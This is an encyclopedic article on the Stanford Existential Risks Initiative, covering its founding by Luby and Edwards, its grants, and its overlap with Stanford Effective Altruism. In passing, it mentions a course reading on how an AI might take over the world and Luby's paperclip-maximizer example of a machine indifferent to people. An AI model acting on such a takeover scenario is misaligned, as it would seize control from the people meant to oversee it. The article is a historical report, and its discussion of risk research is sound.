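# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and Stanford Effective Altruism: Shared Organizers and Division of Labor

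## How Stanford faculty and students started SERI

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a program at Stanford University that supports teaching, student research and conferences on threats to human survival. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, launched it in May 2020 with students from Stanford Effective Altruism (Stanford EA), a student club within the international effective altruism movement. Many of the same students ran both organizations for roughly the first two years. Unlike the club, SERI has faculty directors and is based in a university research center.

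That movement, effective altruism (EA), uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and encourages people to give and choose careers accordingly. At first it mostly urged top graduates in rich countries to take well-paid jobs and donate to causes such as mosquito nets, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post story. Its focus later shifted from global poverty toward the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If future people matter and there could be a great many of them, preventing extinction can seem an unusually good use of a career.

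Gilgallon (2021), writing in the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defined an existential risk as an event that could wipe out humanity or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. The definition includes disasters that leave survivors. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby described one in which people lose all their science and art and live on, largely illiterate, "with no hope of recovery." COVID-19, then in its first months, was nowhere near this severe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. People around SERI often used the two terms interchangeably, and grant documents generally use "global catastrophic risk."

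### The course

SERI grew out of a class that was Luby's idea. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), he grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, by an air command base that he thought especially exposed to Soviet missiles, and he kept thinking about human extinction as he trained in medicine. In the summer of 2017 he wrote to Edwards, whom he had never met, and asked whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Ann Arbor, Michigan. By his own account, Edwards accepted within half an hour. The Washington Post story gives 2018 as the year he joined, which is consistent with a 2017 invitation if planning continued into the next year.

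They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" (THINK 65) in spring 2019 as part of Thinking Matters, a first-year program. They expected about 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020).

The spring 2020 syllabus, Edwards and Luby's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), describes a course on "several plausible scenarios" for extinction or near-extinction within a century. Pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and artificial intelligence each had two lectures. Another lecture covered why people find such scenarios hard to take seriously, with readings on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Students read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and a Ray Bradbury story, and spent the term on one long written project worth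 60 percent of the grade. Five teaching fellows ran the discussion sections.

The course's treatment of AI shows how much the professors' interests already overlapped with those of effective altruists. For the first AI lecture, students read articles on autonomous weapons and China's ambitions. For the second, on "artificial super-intelligence," they read the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, including a chapter on how an AI might take over the world. In a public lecture reported in Stanford University's *What's likely to cause human extinction* (2019), Luby had described a machine, indifferent to people, that turns all living matter into paper clips, a thought experiment well known among people who worry about AI. He also argued that universities are better suited to work on extinction risks than governments, which think short-term, or companies, which have no incentive to protect humanity.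 That is more or less the rationale for SERI, and Luby seems to have reached it independently. Edwards, by contrast, had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about a future machine as smart as a human that could destroy mankind.

### Two approaches and a first grant

Stanford EA was several years old by then. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a student, attended a few of its meetings after his first year. He later told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the effective altruism movement, that the discussions were stimulating but intimidating for newcomers. In September 2019 he began running the group on a part-time grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. He advertised it widely and emphasized career planning more. Effective altruists call this work community building, which means recruiting, teaching and supporting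 people who may join the movement.

Luby told the Daily that he and Edwards were surprised by the interest in the first run of the course. He recalled that an effective altruist, "maybe Kuhan," then contacted them both, and that he also heard from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. He said these conversations led to the idea of helping students build the skills to work on catastrophic risks. Luby gave no dates, but the contacts he described must have happened between the spring 2019 course and the award of the first grant that December.

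On May 22, 2020, two days after publishing its article on the launch, The Daily added a note that Jeyapragasan, the student president, "did not link Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy funding." The note also clarified that he had designed SERI with others. The Daily did not name anyone else as the go-between, and there may not have been one. Open Philanthropy had already supported the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), the Stanford research center where Luby and Edwards were both fellows, so it already had a connection to their center.

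The first grant, $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, is dated December 2019. The grant page, *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, names Stanford University as the recipient and says Luby and Edwards would use the funds for student research and a speaker series, among other things. On paper, the money was for the two professors to expand what they were already doing in class. The page mentions neither SERI nor Stanford EA.

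### The launch and SERI's place at Stanford

SERI opened on May 15, 2020, when the campus was largely empty because of the pandemic. Its first program, a remote summer of research, ran from June 22 to August 28. Applicants had to find a mentor and propose a project, and each student accepted received $7,500. Open Philanthropy paid for between 10 and 20 projects, so the stipends cost between $75,000 and $150,000, which the December grant could have covered. Jeyapragasan, who led some of the work on the program, told the Daily that it had received scores of detailed applications. Climate change was the most common topic.

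The Daily described SERI as "the product of an alliance" between Stanford's Program in Science, Technology and Society (STS), CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community. Luby or Edwards already held a post in each of the first three. Edwards directed STS and was a senior research scholar at CISAC. Luby was a CISAC fellow and associate dean for global health at Stanford's Center for Innovation in Global Health. Some years later, the Stanford Program in Science, Technology & Society's *Postdoctoral Fellowships in Existential Risk*, which advertised research posts at SERI, listed the two co-directors under the same three units. The alliance may therefore have amounted to two professors, backed by their departments, and a group of students. By June 2020 the group had around 20 undergraduates, including alumni of THINK 65 and members of Stanford EA. One of them, Amy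 Dunphy, told the Daily that they wanted a community of people who approached the problem from different angles "and are friends with each other."

SERI is housed in CISAC, which is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. It is linked to STS through Edwards and through a new concentration for STS majors, Catastrophic Risks and Solutions, which also came out of the course. The concentration covers a broader subject than SERI does. Edwards said a student might study, for example, a large Bay Area earthquake or a campaign of genocide.

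CISAC gave SERI standing but did not provide a secure salary for SERI's co-director, Edwards. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, noted in its donor recommendation *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* that Edwards had no tenured position at Stanford and that grants and gifts supported his work. It said another $100,000 a year would help cover part of his salary. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research for the recommendation and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

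### 2019 or 2020

Founders Pledge and the EA Forum wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* both date SERI's founding to 2020, and the wiki entry gives the day as May 15. CISAC, however, described SERI as "Founded in 2019" when it announced the 2023 *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*. CISAC did not explain the earlier year, but two events in 2019 could account for it, the first run of the course in the spring and Open Philanthropy's award in December. The award seems likelier, because it paid for the student research and speakers that SERI went on to offer, and because Open Philanthropy later described its first grant to SERI by name as following the December 2019 support. If so, CISAC dates SERI from its funding, while the other sources date it from its public launch. The date has some bearing on who founded SERI, which later accounts disagree about, since a 2019 founding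 would mainly credit the professors and their funder, while the later date would allow for a larger student role.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy awarded a $250,000 grant before SERI launched and a second grant, of $1.5 million over two years, in January 2021, eight months after the launch, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The Washington Post combined the two grants when it reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI. For the second grant, Open Philanthropy added student fellowships, career development and faculty support to the earlier purposes of research and speakers.

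Open Philanthropy gave a third grant, $210,000 for summer stipends, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) rather than to Stanford. BERI is a separate nonprofit that assists university researchers in this area. At the 2020 rate of $7,500 each, the grant would have paid for 28 students. Its date is uncertain because Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* gives May 2021, while Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which copies the funder's database, gives March. Either date would have been in time for that summer.

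The EA Forum entry also lists $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which ran the recommendation process but was not the donor. Six recommenders entered their estimates of each applicant's value into a shared spreadsheet, and several funders then settled on amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) divides the $125,000 into $69,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and $56,000 from Jed McCaleb, another private donor. The fund warned that some of the recommended grants might fall through for practical reasons. The $60,000 from EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, came from its Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists it as one of 27 grants, with a payout date of April 2 and BERI again as the intermediary.

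Open Philanthropy later gave another $630,000. Its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* places the gift under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." The two earlier grants to Stanford and SERI had been for student education. The new heading could refer to community building in the effective altruist sense, or equally to field-building, which means increasing the number of people and institutions working on a subject, whether or not they belong to a movement.

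| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student education, including research and a speaker series |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn and McCaleb, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Stanford University | $125,000 (recommended) | General support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | SERI | $1,500,000 over two years | Student education, including fellowships, career development and faculty support |
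| March or May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for SERI's summer fellows |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | SERI, through BERI | $60,000 | General support |
| After January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | SERI | $630,000 | General support |

These total $2,775,000, 93 percent of it from Open Philanthropy. Searching for SERI by name in Open Philanthropy's list of grants turns up only the $1.5 million and the $630,000, because the other two went to Stanford and to BERI. The total excludes a separate Open Philanthropy grant to BERI for SERI MATS, a research training program in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) that began under SERI and later became independent. It also excludes Stanford's own contributions, such as Luby's professorship and the teaching fellows who ran the course's discussion sections.

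## Who organized what, 2019 to 2022

Students ran most of SERI's programs. The most prominent of these students was Jeyapragasan, who was already organizing Stanford EA on his grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports local effective altruism groups. Stanford University later hired him to work on SERI.

### Jeyapragasan's two jobs

Jeyapragasan got the first job partly by luck. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he went to a CEA retreat for student organizers in 2019 only because another member of Stanford EA could not go. There he learned that CEA gave grants to people who ran local groups. He had planned to work as a teaching assistant during his master's degree, and organizing seemed a much better use of his time. CEA approved him around April 2019 and paid him for 20 hours a week from September. In August 2021, he estimated that he had spent about 40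 hours a week on effective altruism, including reading and conversation, while he finished the degree. He thought the essential parts of the job would have taken 10 to 20 hours a week.

The group Jeyapragasan took over had held weekly discussions and occasional talks for a few years without gaining any committed new members, and Jake McKinnon was effectively its only organizer. In 2019 McKinnon began looking for successors and spent a lot of time with a few newer members, including Jeyapragasan. He later said he regretted not starting the search until his last year of college.

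By May 2020 Jeyapragasan was president of Stanford EA and, according to The Stanford Daily, a "student collaborator" in SERI. He still had the CEA grant that December, seven months after SERI's launch, and in August 2021 he still called himself a CEA grantee. CEA, an effective altruist organization, was therefore supporting one of SERI's main organizers during SERI's first months, through a grant meant for Stanford EA. That money does not appear among SERI's own grants. It is unclear how much of it paid for work on SERI. He worked about twice the hours CEA paid for, so he may have done all his SERI work in the unpaid half.

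By mid-2022 Jeyapragasan was SERI's program director, on a Stanford salary, and its only full-time employee, although he expected SERI to hire more staff soon. Student organizers did most of the remaining work. Luby and Edwards taught the course, set high-level strategy and handled administration. Before taking the post, Jeyapragasan had asked experienced people in the effective altruism movement what he should do after graduating. Nearly all recommended full-time community building and were enthusiastic about SERI in particular. He saw the Stanford job as a continuation of his work for CEA.

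### Other shared organizers

Jeyapragasan identified one other person with a role in both organizations, a Stanford EA board member he called only Oliver. Oliver overhauled how the club brought in new members and ran much of SERI's 2021 summer program, although several other people also worked on the program. Jeyapragasan also listed SERI's first conference among the things board members had done within a year of getting involved. He thanked the club's core team for its work on both organizations and wrote that many people on the team spent a significant part of their time on that work.

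In August 2021, he claimed that Stanford EA had started and run most of SERI's programming. "Most" seems accurate, because when he listed the conference and the summer program among Stanford EA's achievements, he added that the club had run them "together with other SERI organizers." This implies that some people worked for SERI without belonging to the club. SERI's student group had also included both club members and non-members in June 2020.

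Stanford EA has since made a larger claim on its alumni page, *Meet the Team*, which credits Jeyapragasan and Stanford EA members with founding SERI and leaves out the professors. Earlier, in 2021, Jeyapragasan wrote that starting SERI would have been impossible without its faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. His account deserves more weight because he was there and was crediting others. The alumni page seems less reliable, since it still has a placeholder entry named "Alumni Name."

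### How Stanford EA grew

In August 2021 Jeyapragasan wrote that a year of work had turned a group with one organizer into one of the largest in the movement. He soon qualified this on the EA Forum (as kuhanj), telling an organizer at another university that most of the growth had come in the academic year 2020–21. The first year had mostly gone into finding five to ten dedicated organizers and starting SERI. The club was therefore still small when it started SERI, and grew rapidly afterward.

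The pandemic helped Stanford EA grow. In December 2020, kuhanj reported in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* that the group had about twice as many active organizers and about twice as much weekly programming as before the pandemic. Because events had moved online, the organizers opened most of them to people outside Stanford. Their main program was the introductory fellowship, a discussion course on effective altruism with weekly readings, which groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus University helped run. It had 300 participants in one term, and Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that finding enough discussion leaders had been "pretty chaotic."

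In the fellowship's first version, 15 to 20 students met weekly as a single group over catered food, and only one became more involved afterward, largely because of a friendship with an organizer. Jeyapragasan then put each organizer in charge of two to five students. Attendance improved and more people did the reading. After that, five to ten Stanford students wanted to do more after each round, and one to three a quarter became highly engaged organizers. Since the club's organizers also staffed SERI, the fellowship probably supplied some of SERI's workers.

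He cared more about those few than about total attendance. He estimated that by August 2021 the club had introduced more than 500 people to effective altruism through the first worldwide rounds of CEA's online programs. Over the same two years, about ten people had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to being very committed to careers based on it. He thought perhaps half of the most committed members would not have become so committed without the group. That estimate is hard to check because nobody knows what those students would have done otherwise.

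Jeyapragasan advised other organizers to talk to students about careers, which interested them much more than donations, and to follow up in person. He also wanted members to be close friends. At Stanford, the core group had a default dining hall for lunch, and some of them lived together during the pandemic. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that he was uneasy about encouraging people to live together because it could lead to romantic complications and the loss of friends outside the movement. Jeyapragasan answered that students often live with friends and that the benefits usually outweighed the drawbacks. He believed these friendships made members willing to do more for the group, which may be one reason so few people could run so many programs under two names.

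Some of what he tried did not work. Members often skipped the one-on-one calls that the club arranged for them, and few people came to the weekly discussions. His more serious regret by 2022, he told 80,000 Hours, was that he had neglected the club's most involved members by trying to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact," with big programs and as much outreach as possible. He did not say whether SERI, whose programs were growing just as fast, had the same problem.

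### Dividing the programs

Stanford EA and SERI do not seem to have published an agreement on who would do what, so the division below is inferred from the programs they advertised and from organizers' accounts. Broadly, Stanford EA taught people about effective altruism and helped them plan careers around it, while SERI offered research and events on existential risk to people who might have no interest in the movement.

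| Program | Name it ran under | Audience | Organizers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship | Stanford EA | Stanford students, then anyone online from spring 2020 | Club organizers, sometimes with groups elsewhere | Teach effective altruism and find committed members |
| Career planning | Stanford EA | Members, especially those who had finished the fellowship | Club organizers | Help members find careers that do the most good |
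| One-on-one talks and socials | Stanford EA | New and existing members | Club organizers | Give advice and build friendships |
| Reading groups | Both | Students at Stanford and elsewhere | Stanford EA members | Study particular risks in more depth |
| Summer research fellowship | SERI | Stanford students in 2020, opened worldwide in 2021 | Students and Jeyapragasan, with Oxford researchers in 2021 | Mentored research on existential risk |
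| Policy careers speaker series | SERI | People considering US policy work | Stanford EA board members, with people in Washington | Explain how to enter the field |
| Conferences | SERI | Faculty, professionals and students | Students and Jeyapragasan | Connect people working on existential risk with newcomers |
| Preventing Human Extinction | Stanford course | First-year students | Luby and Edwards | Undergraduate teaching |

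The division was least clear for the reading groups. In 2021 Founders Pledge listed four under SERI: one on AI safety, one on biosecurity, one on existential risk and the social sciences, and one on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. But in December 2020 kuhanj had described the *Precipice* and AI safety groups as Stanford EA's, and had traced the biosecurity group to a social event that the club held with effective altruists at Cambridge. In August 2021 he credited Stanford EA board members with the social sciences group too. By his account, then, the club had some part in all four. The groups may have begun there and moved to SERI, or both organizations may have advertised the same groups. More than half the people in the spring 2020 *Precipice* group were not from Stanford.

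A speaker series on US policy careers, held online in the summer of 2021, has a similar history. The Nonlinear Library's *US Policy Careers Speaker Series* (2021), an audio version of the EA Forum announcement, lists SERI and "DC-based members of our community" as the organizers. Jeyapragasan listed what appears to be the same series among the projects of Stanford EA's board, and said it came out of conversations at SERI's first conference. SERI later organized a second series with more than a dozen speakers, this time calling its Washington partners "policy professionals."

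### The summer research fellowship

The summer research program belonged more clearly to SERI, although the club's members did much of the work. Jeyapragasan started it mainly because students worried about existential risk had few concrete ways to try working on it. In 2020 it was open only to Stanford students. The following April he announced in *Summer Research Internship* (2021) that people anywhere could apply for ten weeks of online research. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, was not offering its own summer fellowship that year, and its staff helped run SERI's instead.

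About 70 people took part in 2021. At the 2020 rate of $7,500 each, their stipends would have cost $525,000, two and a half times what Open Philanthropy gave for SERI's summer fellows that year. SERI must have paid less per person, used other money or left some participants unpaid. Jeyapragasan wrote that the organizers were running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism that summer, and acknowledged that this was partly because of the gap at Oxford.

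In a guide to writing proposals, SERI asked applicants for projects that might reduce, even very slightly, the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. A study of the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, was within its scope, but a study of how climate change affects health in California was not. Each proposal had to set out a question and a method in under 500 words, argue that the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and acknowledge its main uncertainties.

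The guide directed applicants to effective altruist literature without asking them to support the movement. Its first recommended reading was an article by 80,000 Hours, and it also suggested the EA Forum alongside academic research centers. It described one list of biosecurity projects as written for effective altruists but relevant to anyone interested in the subject. The organizers evidently expected applications from people outside the movement and wanted them to learn how effective altruists thought about risk.

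The featured projects in SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* include a model of a global bird flu outbreak, a study of what people could eat if something blocked out the sun, and one on Indian public opinion and nuclear risk. These fit the guide well. Others, such as a project on managing "novel ecosystems," have a less obvious connection to human extinction, at least judging by their titles.

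For 2022 the program moved to Berkeley, where fellows would work in person and be paid. Sage Bergerson announced it in *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022). SERI could not help with visas, so it offered applicants from abroad a remote version. The organizers mainly wanted undergraduates and graduate students, but anyone could apply. Besides research on AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, they now invited projects on field-building.

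### The 2021 and 2022 conferences

SERI held its first Stanford Existential Risks Conference on April 17 and 18, 2021, and its second on February 26 and 27, 2022. Both were free and online. Jeyapragasan announced them on the EA Forum, where most readers would already have been effective altruists. He named only SERI as host, and the events had their own website. In August 2021 he said that he and student organizers had run the first one almost entirely by themselves.

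The announcements described an academic and professional meeting. For 2021, SERI particularly wanted faculty, professionals and students who were highly motivated to work on existential risk. The first of its two EA Forum notices for 2022 was for faculty, students and professionals. The second specified graduate students, and reserved some places for undergraduates and others who knew the subject well. This audience was narrower than the club's, but the application took three to five minutes, so the organizers may not have been very selective. More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended in 2021.

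The speakers came from inside and outside effective altruism. In 2021 they included Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Habiba Islam of 80,000 Hours also spoke, and SERI asked EA Forum readers to suggest questions for them. Luby was on a panel about teaching longtermism. Russell returned in 2022, when the advertised speakers also included William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

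Conference attendees could go to talks and panels and arrange private meetings with possible employers, funders or mentors. In 2021 they could ask for a free copy of *The Precipice*. In 2022 SERI promised to mail one to everyone it accepted and offered selected attendees mentorship and introductions. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that SERI directed people interested in careers to 80,000 Hours' advice. Stanford EA did much the same for its members. Jeyapragasan believed the 2021 conference had helped inspire the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a similar program in England.

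### Partners and shared recruitment

SERI openly worked with several outside groups. Besides working with the Oxford researchers and the people in Washington, its members helped Cambridge's effective altruism group develop and run a course on AI safety. Stanford EA shared far more people with SERI than any of these partners did, but it was not a named co-host of the conferences or the summer programs. The organizers may have thought a formal partnership unnecessary because they were largely the same people. Most of the evidence that the two organizations worked together is of shared people, and the reading groups are the closest thing to a program that both ran.

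Recruitment went in both directions. In *Summer Research Internship*, Jeyapragasan asked readers to tell members of effective altruism groups about SERI's program. Stanford EA encouraged people who had finished its introductory fellowship to join reading groups, including those that Founders Pledge listed under SERI. In 2022 Jeyapragasan said he was most excited about SERI's work to make it easier for students to move from a first interest in existential risk to full-time work on it. A Stanford student could already start with Stanford EA's fellowship, join a reading group and then apply to do summer research at SERI, with some of the same organizers at every stage.

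## Academic program or effective altruist outreach

Accounts of SERI differ on whether it led students into an academic field or a movement. Founders Pledge presented it as a faculty program at a respected research center. Stanford EA claims to have created it, and the Washington Post described it as part of a donor-funded effort to interest students in AI risk. These accounts can all be partly true, since a faculty program can have student founders and a donor with its own aims.

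### The faculty program

Founders Pledge traced SERI to Luby and Edwards's course and thought SERI's main job was to build an academic discipline around existential risk. It argued that Stanford and CISAC gave the initiative credibility and the power to bring important people together. CISAC's last co-director, Colin Kahl, had become US under secretary of defense for policy, and Condoleezza Rice had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship. If SERI succeeded, other leading universities might copy it, because their administrators watch what their peers do.

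Founders Pledge also had an academic problem in mind. It quoted Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, who said that academics tend to regard very applied work as intellectually undemanding, so doctoral students interested in existential risk often put it off until later in their careers. A prestigious Stanford fellowship might persuade some of them not to wait. CISAC wanted about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher who would also teach one or two undergraduate courses, a plan that has little to do with recruiting undergraduates to a club.

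In mid-2022, SERI had recently held a hiring round for postdocs. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he believed "Preventing Human Extinction" had recently had the highest enrollment of any Thinking Matters course two years running. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* describes SERI's work as hosting and promoting academic scholarship, and does not mention effective altruism.

Founders Pledge's recommendation is not independent evidence of SERI's quality, because it relied on research by Open Philanthropy, which had given Founders Pledge unrelated grants. It also counted Open Philanthropy's funding of SERI as a reason to trust SERI. These ties matter less for its account of SERI's origins, because Luby and Edwards had told The Stanford Daily much the same story about the course. Founders Pledge acknowledged that SERI had no long track record and that its effects would be slow and hard to measure.

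### The student creation

In *The Stanford EA Manifesto*, Stanford Effective Altruism writes "We founded SERI" and claims to have "incubated" MATS. The manifesto uses Open Philanthropy's new name, so the club wrote or revised it years after SERI's launch. It is also a recruiting document, which gives the club a reason to claim as much credit as it can.

There is still a good case for the claim. In spring 2019 the professors had a popular course but no wider program. Students helped design the summer research program and did most of the work of running SERI's events. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that SERI began with a "pretty open-ended mandate" to promote education and research on existential risk at Stanford, and that the conference came out of his habit of brainstorming new projects. Because the mandate was so open, the people who decided how to carry it out did much of the work of founding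 the organization.

But a student club could not have opened a program at CISAC or put anyone on Stanford's payroll. Jeyapragasan agreed when Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the university would have hired him only with support from academics. He had already acknowledged in 2021 that SERI needed its faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. Even the EA Forum entry, which comes from within the movement, calls SERI a collaboration between faculty and students. The club could fairly claim to have co-founded SERI.

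### The recruitment effort

Nitasha Tiku's July 2023 Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, is about wealthy donors "recruiting an army of elite college students" to work on the danger of rogue AI. In her one paragraph on SERI, Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch it, and that it supported student research in AI safety, held an annual conference and sponsored a student AI safety group. She omitted SERI's support for research on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, although she named all three as subjects of the professors' course. A reader could easily mistake SERI for an AI safety organization, although climate change had been the most common topic among its first applicants.

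The critics quoted in Tiku's report were talking about the AI safety movement and did not comment on SERI. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen worried that hyping fears about AI would slow the technology down. Gebru's objection could apply to SERI's work on AI, but hardly to a student modeling a bird flu outbreak.

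The funder's records provide better evidence for this view. Open Philanthropy filed its $1.5 million grant to SERI under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and a later $630,000 grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building." According to Open Philanthropy, its capacity building team was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and looks for people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees." The old name makes it more likely that the foundation meant the $630,000 at least partly to help the movement grow. This evidence is not conclusive, because the team changed its name and SERI may not have shared the funder's purpose.

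Open Philanthropy replied to the Post twice. In the Post's report, its spokesperson Mike Levine said that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that they and the more speculative dangers both arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. Aaron Gertler, an Open Philanthropy employee, gave a longer answer on July 6 in Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), a discussion on the EA Forum. He compared worries about catastrophic AI to worries about large rises in sea level, which nobody sees as a distraction from today's extreme weather. The comparison works well for public concern but less well for students choosing careers, because someone who spends a career on one problem mostly cannot spend it on the other.

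In the same discussion, Gertler also disputed the impression that the Post's figures gave. He said "nearly half a billion dollars" was a fair total for eight years of spending on AI, but less than 5 percent of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. He added that the $80,000 a year a student organizer could receive was for full-time work in an expensive city, and that most got far less. He gave a typical group's budget as about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. The total, about $7,500, is the same as one SERI summer stipend in 2020.

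The 5 percent figure is good evidence against the suggestion that Open Philanthropy spent most of this money on students, but it is less reassuring about SERI. Five percent of half a billion dollars is $25 million, and Open Philanthropy's two grants to SERI by name totaled $2.13 million. If Gertler counted both as student spending, SERI alone received at least 8 percent of the student money. The two grants also made up about three-quarters of SERI's known outside funding.

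One other reader of the discussion thought Tiku's report was acceptable and fairly supportive in tone, while another objected to loaded words such as "enthralled" and thought she mainly wanted controversy. Neither discussed her paragraph on SERI. The opinions of a few critics, a foundation's staff and some forum readers, along with the organizers' recollections, do not show what Stanford's students or faculty in general thought of SERI, and high enrollment shows only that the course was popular.

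### The directors' views

Edwards and Luby disagreed about AI, and neither spoke about effective altruism as a member would. Edwards told Tiku that online forums worked somewhat like peer review, because authors revised their posts in response to comments. He liked the readable writing but objected that it bypassed expert vetting, and he called the result "a kind of alternate universe" that left academics out. He also dismissed the idea that AI could seize enough computers to end humanity, and expected people to remain "in the loop" for 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat, though ChatGPT and the models that followed had convinced him there should be room for AI safety.

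To Tiku, Luby seemed persuaded by the arguments about AI. He had changed the order of his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks, but he said that no one needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be genuinely concerned. Someone committed to the movement probably wouldn't put it that way. Luby took the danger seriously and treated effective altruism as optional, which is close to how Founders Pledge had presented SERI to donors. Both men were speaking in 2023, however, and may have thought differently when SERI began.

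### Who set the content

The professors decided what to teach in their course. Open Philanthropy named them as the people who planned to use its $1.5 million, in a description that SERI's staff reviewed before publication. They were therefore formally in charge, but in practice they set high-level strategy and left most of the programs to Jeyapragasan and the students, who had considerable freedom to choose speakers, readings and selection criteria.

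SERI's guide for summer applicants is the most detailed evidence of what that meant. In it, SERI referred students to posts on the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, which it labeled "informal." Edwards later complained about this kind of writing. SERI also referred students to Google Scholar and to publications from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and academic centers at Cambridge and Georgetown. Edwards might have objected to some of the reading list, but SERI did not exclude academic sources.

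The guide's strict focus on worst-case scenarios seems to owe less to the professors. Edwards wanted students in his new concentration to be able to study earthquakes. Under existential risks, Luby's lab lists a 2025 study of the mental health of teenagers exposed to floods in Bangladesh. SERI would probably have rejected that as a summer project, since the guide ruled out a study of climate change and health in California. The lab's list is not a list of SERI projects, and the guide is unsigned, but the contrast suggests that the student organizers, or the effective altruists who advised them, had a large say in what counted as existential risk research. Applicants then chose their own topics within those limits.

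### Research and careers

Even those who saw SERI as academic wanted it to influence students' careers. Founders Pledge hoped for a "talent pipeline" and thought SERI could plausibly persuade students to devote all or part of their working lives to existential risk. In a message to donors that Founders Pledge published, SERI promised new generations of experts who would do policy research and influence public policy. Jeyapragasan said that people interested in existential risk had almost nothing like the standard books on job interviews, plentiful internships and first-year programs available to software engineering students.

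Whether SERI counts as outreach depends more on whether it wanted people to join a field or a movement than on whether it had a career aim, since professional schools and doctoral programs have one too. Jeyapragasan roughly measured Stanford EA's success by the number of members who were highly engaged with the effective altruism community and were planning careers around doing the most good. SERI does not seem to have published a measure of its own, but in 2022 Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to see more work on building particular fields, outside the usual local groups.

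In the same interview, Wiblin raised a criticism then circulating among effective altruists that groups which count their committed members start trying to convert people when they should be informing them. Jeyapragasan sympathized. He wanted members to think hard about how to do the most good, and did not want organizers to say whatever would get people working on a chosen problem. This is a reasonable defense of Stanford EA, which would have succeeded with a student who thought carefully and decided to work on malaria. It is harder to apply to SERI, which had chosen its problems from the start and would have lost that student.

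SERI cared about the research itself, since it asked more of applicants than recruitment alone required. They had to propose a specific method and a project that a student could finish in ten weeks, and show that they had read earlier work. SERI also asked who might use the findings and how the research would reach them. Jeyapragasan nevertheless described the summer program mainly as a way for students to try research, find mentors and meet others with the same interest. For beginners with ten weeks, those benefits were probably more certain than a reduction in existential risk.

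### Shared beliefs

SERI did not require people to be effective altruists. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that people did not have to accept effective altruism or longtermism to make progress on existential risk, and cited Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives several reasons for working on it. The application guide is consistent with his account, since it contained no questions about applicants' moral philosophy.

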